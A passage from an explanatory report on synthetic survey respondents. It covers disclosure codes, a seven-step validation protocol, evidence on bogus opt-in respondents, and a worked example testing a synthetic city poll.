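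The task force is stricter about disclosure. Researchers must report what the AI did, whether and how people checked it, and how many humans answered. They should not call synthetic data a "poll" or a "survey", and the task force's sample statement warns that synthetic responses cannot have a margin of error. However, the model's name and the prompts appear only on a second list, which the task force urges journals to make compulsory. A company could therefore meet the minimum without naming its model or reporting how large its errors were in testing.

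The main international code has a similar gap. ESOMAR, an association of market researchers, revised it with the International Chamber of Commerce in June 2025. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries endorse the code, and ESOMAR's members must follow it, according to Daily Research News Online's *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul* (2025). As summarised in Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, the code requires researchers to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and to tell the public if published results used synthetic data. A company can meet these disclosure requirements and still sell a bad estimate.

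Digital twins also raise a question of consent, because people who answered a survey may not expect a company to build a simulated respondent from their answers. In *Code in Action*, the Insights Association, an American trade body, advises researchers to explain this use in plain terms and to consider carefully whether to use older data if the consent form didn't mention it.

Several survey institutes refuse to replace human respondents with synthetic ones. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* explains that Pew interviews only real people and uses AI respondents only in experiments. Pew sees polling as a way to give the public a voice, so it would still have a reason to interview people even if the models became accurate. Verian's *What is “Synthetic Sample”* takes the same position, especially for research that informs public policy. Both organisations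 have a stake in human surveys, though they may still be right.

Vendors complain that most independent studies test synthetic respondents that the researchers made themselves with a general-purpose model, and that a commercial product might do better. NAXION's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* points out that this happens because vendors rarely offer their products for outside assessment, so it is largely up to them to fix it.

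### A call for standards in organisational research

Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, call for validation protocols and reporting standards in research on organisations but don't supply a checklist. Their argument rests on a survey of 420 Silicon Valley software developers, which included many questions they believe nobody had asked before. They had leading models each generate 420 synthetic developers to answer the same questions.

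The models got the demographics roughly right but missed the surprising results. For example, 74% of the real developers would build a feature that restricts freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the synthetic ones. The models' answers were also more like one another's than like the humans'. Anyone who checked one model against another without human data would have taken their agreement as confirmation that the answers were accurate.

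One instruction put the models at a disadvantage. In reply to a question from ChatGPT, the researchers asked for answers that reflected likely patterns rather than random ones, which encourages conventional answers. The paper also gives contradictory figures for how many synthetic developers agreed that a chief executive's views shape a company's products. In one passage the share is at most half for every model, and in another it is at least 75%. Readers could check which is correct if the raw synthetic answers were public.

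### A protocol in seven steps

The task force's criteria let each researcher choose which tests to run. The following procedure is more specific, and each step guards against a failure already seen in Twitter forecasts or silicon samples.

1. Fix the model, prompt and scoring in advance. This guards against analytic flexibility. The public plan should cover the model's version and settings, the order of facts in each persona, the treatment of refusals, the measure of error and the pass mark. Companies can alter or withdraw a model, so the researcher should also save every raw answer.

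2. Test on unpublished questions or future events. This guards against back-casting and training-data leakage. Pollsters always have some unpublished questions, namely the ones they are about to ask, and the model can answer them before the interviews begin. The test needs plenty of questions. If the size of the error typically varies by 5 points from one question to the next, an average over five questions is uncertain by about 4.4 points either way, and an average over thirty by 1.8.

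3. Compare the results with simple baselines. This guards against mistaking an easy prediction for skill, as when tweet counts picked out incumbents. One baseline is the latest poll on a similar question. Another is a small random sample. On questions that divide the public about evenly, *n* random people who all reply have an expected MAE of about 40/√*n* points. A synthetic sample with an MAE of 8 points is therefore about as accurate as (40/8)² = 25 people, however many personas it contains.

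4. Report spread and subgroups as well as averages. This guards against errors that cancel out in the total. Researchers should also check how answers go together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, did this for 28 models on 52 attitude questions. One of their measures is how much of the variation in people's attitudes a single dimension can explain, which will be too high if the personas are too consistent.

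5. Repeat the test across models and dates. This guards against results peculiar to one model, and against drift. The researcher should publish the whole range of estimates and rerun a fixed set of questions at intervals, as Rothschild and colleagues suggest. A company that tracks opinion over time should run the old and new models side by side before switching. Wide disagreement between models is a warning, but as the developer survey showed, close agreement proves little.

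6. Keep a human sample for rectification. This guards against bias, which extra personas cannot reduce. The sample should be random and recent. The people whose answers correct the estimate should not be the ones whose answers the researcher used to choose the model.

7. Label the output as modelled. This guards against readers mistaking a prediction for a measurement. In place of a margin of error, the label can give the method's record, such as "average error of 8 points on 30 earlier questions".

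The first three steps can save the cost of the rest. A method that loses to last year's poll doesn't need a subgroup analysis.

### How much to demand for each use

Not every use needs all seven steps.

| Use | What has to be true | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting a questionnaire | Some of the problems it finds are real | 7 |
| Filling in missing answers | Predictions match the answers people would have given | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
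| Choosing which treatments to test in an experiment | The predicted order of effects is about right | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| Replacing respondents in research or policy | Totals, groups and relationships are all close | All |
| Producing preference data | Choices match those of the intended people, including close calls | All |

Researchers can pilot a questionnaire on personas to find faults, such as a rule that sends people to the wrong question. They can confirm each fault by looking at the questionnaire, so it hardly matters whether the personas resemble real people. But personas may not be confused by a question that confuses people, so a human pilot is still needed even if the personas find no faults. Miklian and colleagues suggest another modest use, in which a team runs the synthetic survey first, treats the answers as a record of conventional wisdom, and then looks for where real people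 depart from it.

Researchers can test a model that fills in missing survey answers by hiding some known answers and having the model predict them. This test is too easy because it hides answers at random, and people usually don't skip questions at random. If people with high incomes tend to skip the income question, a model could predict every hidden income correctly and still guess too low for the people who skipped it. The researcher has to persuade some of those people to answer, and test the model on their answers, before relying on it for the others.

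Replacing human respondents requires the most evidence, and step 6 means that some humans have to answer anyway. Rothschild and colleagues also suspect that models are less accurate for the populations that are expensive to reach, where replacing respondents would save the most money.

For preference data, the full list applies only if the model's choices are meant to represent people's choices, not if the model is applying a written standard. The pass mark should then cover how people split between two replies, not just which one most of them prefer. People who did not contribute to the training data should also judge the finished assistant.

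### Whether human surveys are good enough to judge by

Defenders of synthetic respondents can object that human surveys are too poor to validate them against. The best evidence for this is Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026), which studied 11,114 American adults who had signed themselves up for online surveys and answered one just after the 2024 election. Some were bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward.

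To catch them, Mercer asked about things that almost certainly weren't true of anybody in the sample. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist. In all, 18% claimed at least one of four such things. Answer order also affected the results, with 43% saying undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first and 34% when it came second.

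A synthetic sample in which nobody had been to space would look 10 points wrong against these data. A bad sample can also look accurate. Before any screening, the respondents split 48% to 48% between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, within 2 points of the true share for each. Removing those who failed the trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead, and a commercial screening service widened it to 6 points. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but the bogus ones had hidden this by leaning towards Trump. The bogus respondents may have named Trump because he won, since in an earlier Pew study, respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed by wide margins to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020.

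Cleaning the data can make it worse. Mercer kept only respondents who matched a national list of voters, which removed 64% of the sample. The average effect of answer order rose from 7 points to 9, because the filter also removed many honest people who had declined to give their names and addresses.

A close match with an opt-in survey is weak evidence for a synthetic sample, because bots may have completed some of the survey responses. Random samples recruited by post largely avoid this problem, since cheating earns far less money. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bot accounts that each completed 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece could earn $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's panel who had AI answer for them would earn about $22.

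Random samples also suffer from low response rates, but a researcher can allow for the resulting error. If the survey's errors and the model's errors are unrelated, the square of the typical difference between their results is the sum of the squares of their typical errors. If a synthetic sample and a survey typically differ by 8 points and the survey is typically off by 4, the model's typical error is √(8² − 4²) = 6.9 points. The survey's error therefore accounts for only about one point of the difference.

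The errors may well be correlated, since models learn partly from published surveys. If the correlation were 0.5, the same 8-point gap would imply a model error of 9.2 points. A poor benchmark can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Without good human data, the model's defenders can't show that it is accurate either.

### What can stand in for an election result

Official records can often show how people actually behaved. Among the registered voters in Mercer's sample, 84% said they had voted in 2024, while Pew's check against voting records suggests that about 77% did. Large government surveys can also provide benchmarks. Slides published by the Washington Statistical Society describe a 2021 test in which Pew put 27 questions with known answers to six samples of about 5,000 people each, three opt-in and three recruited by address.

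Questions that can be checked against official figures are a better test of human samples than of synthetic ones. If a human sample has the right share of people with health insurance, it probably includes a reasonable mix of people. A synthetic sample may match that share because the official figure was in the model's training data, or because the personas already specified who was insured.

There is no record of people's true opinions to check against, so the best available check is a new random sample of people answering the same questions at the same time. The polling firm SSRS uses a parallel sample of this kind to look for bad opt-in data, according to its *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*. Researchers can also split the human sample at random and see how well one half predicts the other. If the halves differ by 3 points on average, a model should not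 fail validation for missing one of them by 3 points.

Some predictions can be checked against later outcomes. A company can compare predicted interest in a product with its sales, and a government can compare a predicted treatment effect with the result of a trial. For preference data, the nearest equivalent is to have several new people from the intended population judge each pair of replies.

### An invented poll, step by step

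Suppose a company tells a city council that 58% of residents support a parking levy to pay for free buses. It says the figure comes from a poll of 10,000 residents with a margin of error of 1 point, but all 10,000 respondents are synthetic.

| Step | What the council finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choices fixed in advance | The company had published its model, prompt and scoring | Pass |
| 2. Unpublished questions | It predicted 30 answers before the city's yearly survey of a random sample, with an MAE of 8 points | Pass |
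| 3. Baselines | Regional polls on similar subjects missed by 9 points, and 100 random people from the city's survey by 4 | Beats only the regional polls |
| 4. Spread and subgroups | Drivers and non-drivers differed by 24 points on average in the survey and by 50 in the model | Fail |
| 5. Other models | Three other models put support for the levy at 46%, 55% and 63% | Fail |
| 6. Human sample | Nobody has asked a resident about the levy | Fail |
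| 7. Label | "Poll", with a margin of error | Fail |

The comparison in step 3 slightly favors the 100 people, because they share any nonresponse bias in the survey they come from. Even so, an MAE of 8 points means the 10,000 synthetic residents are about as accurate as 25 real ones. A sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the company's figure is consistent with a true value anywhere from 38% to 78%.

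The council then pays for interviews with 400 randomly chosen residents, and 47% of them support the levy. The model predicts 56% support among the same 400 people and 58% across the whole city, and its answers correlate with theirs at 0.2. If the two sets of answers are equally spread out, the best weight on the model is also 0.2, and the corrected estimate is 47 + 0.2 × (58 − 56) = 47.4%, give or take 5 points.

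The model has changed the estimate by less than half a point. The company can no longer claim the majority in its headline, and the council can't claim a majority against the levy either. The synthetic residents would have been more useful before the interviews, when their answers might have revealed that the draft question didn't say who would be exempt.
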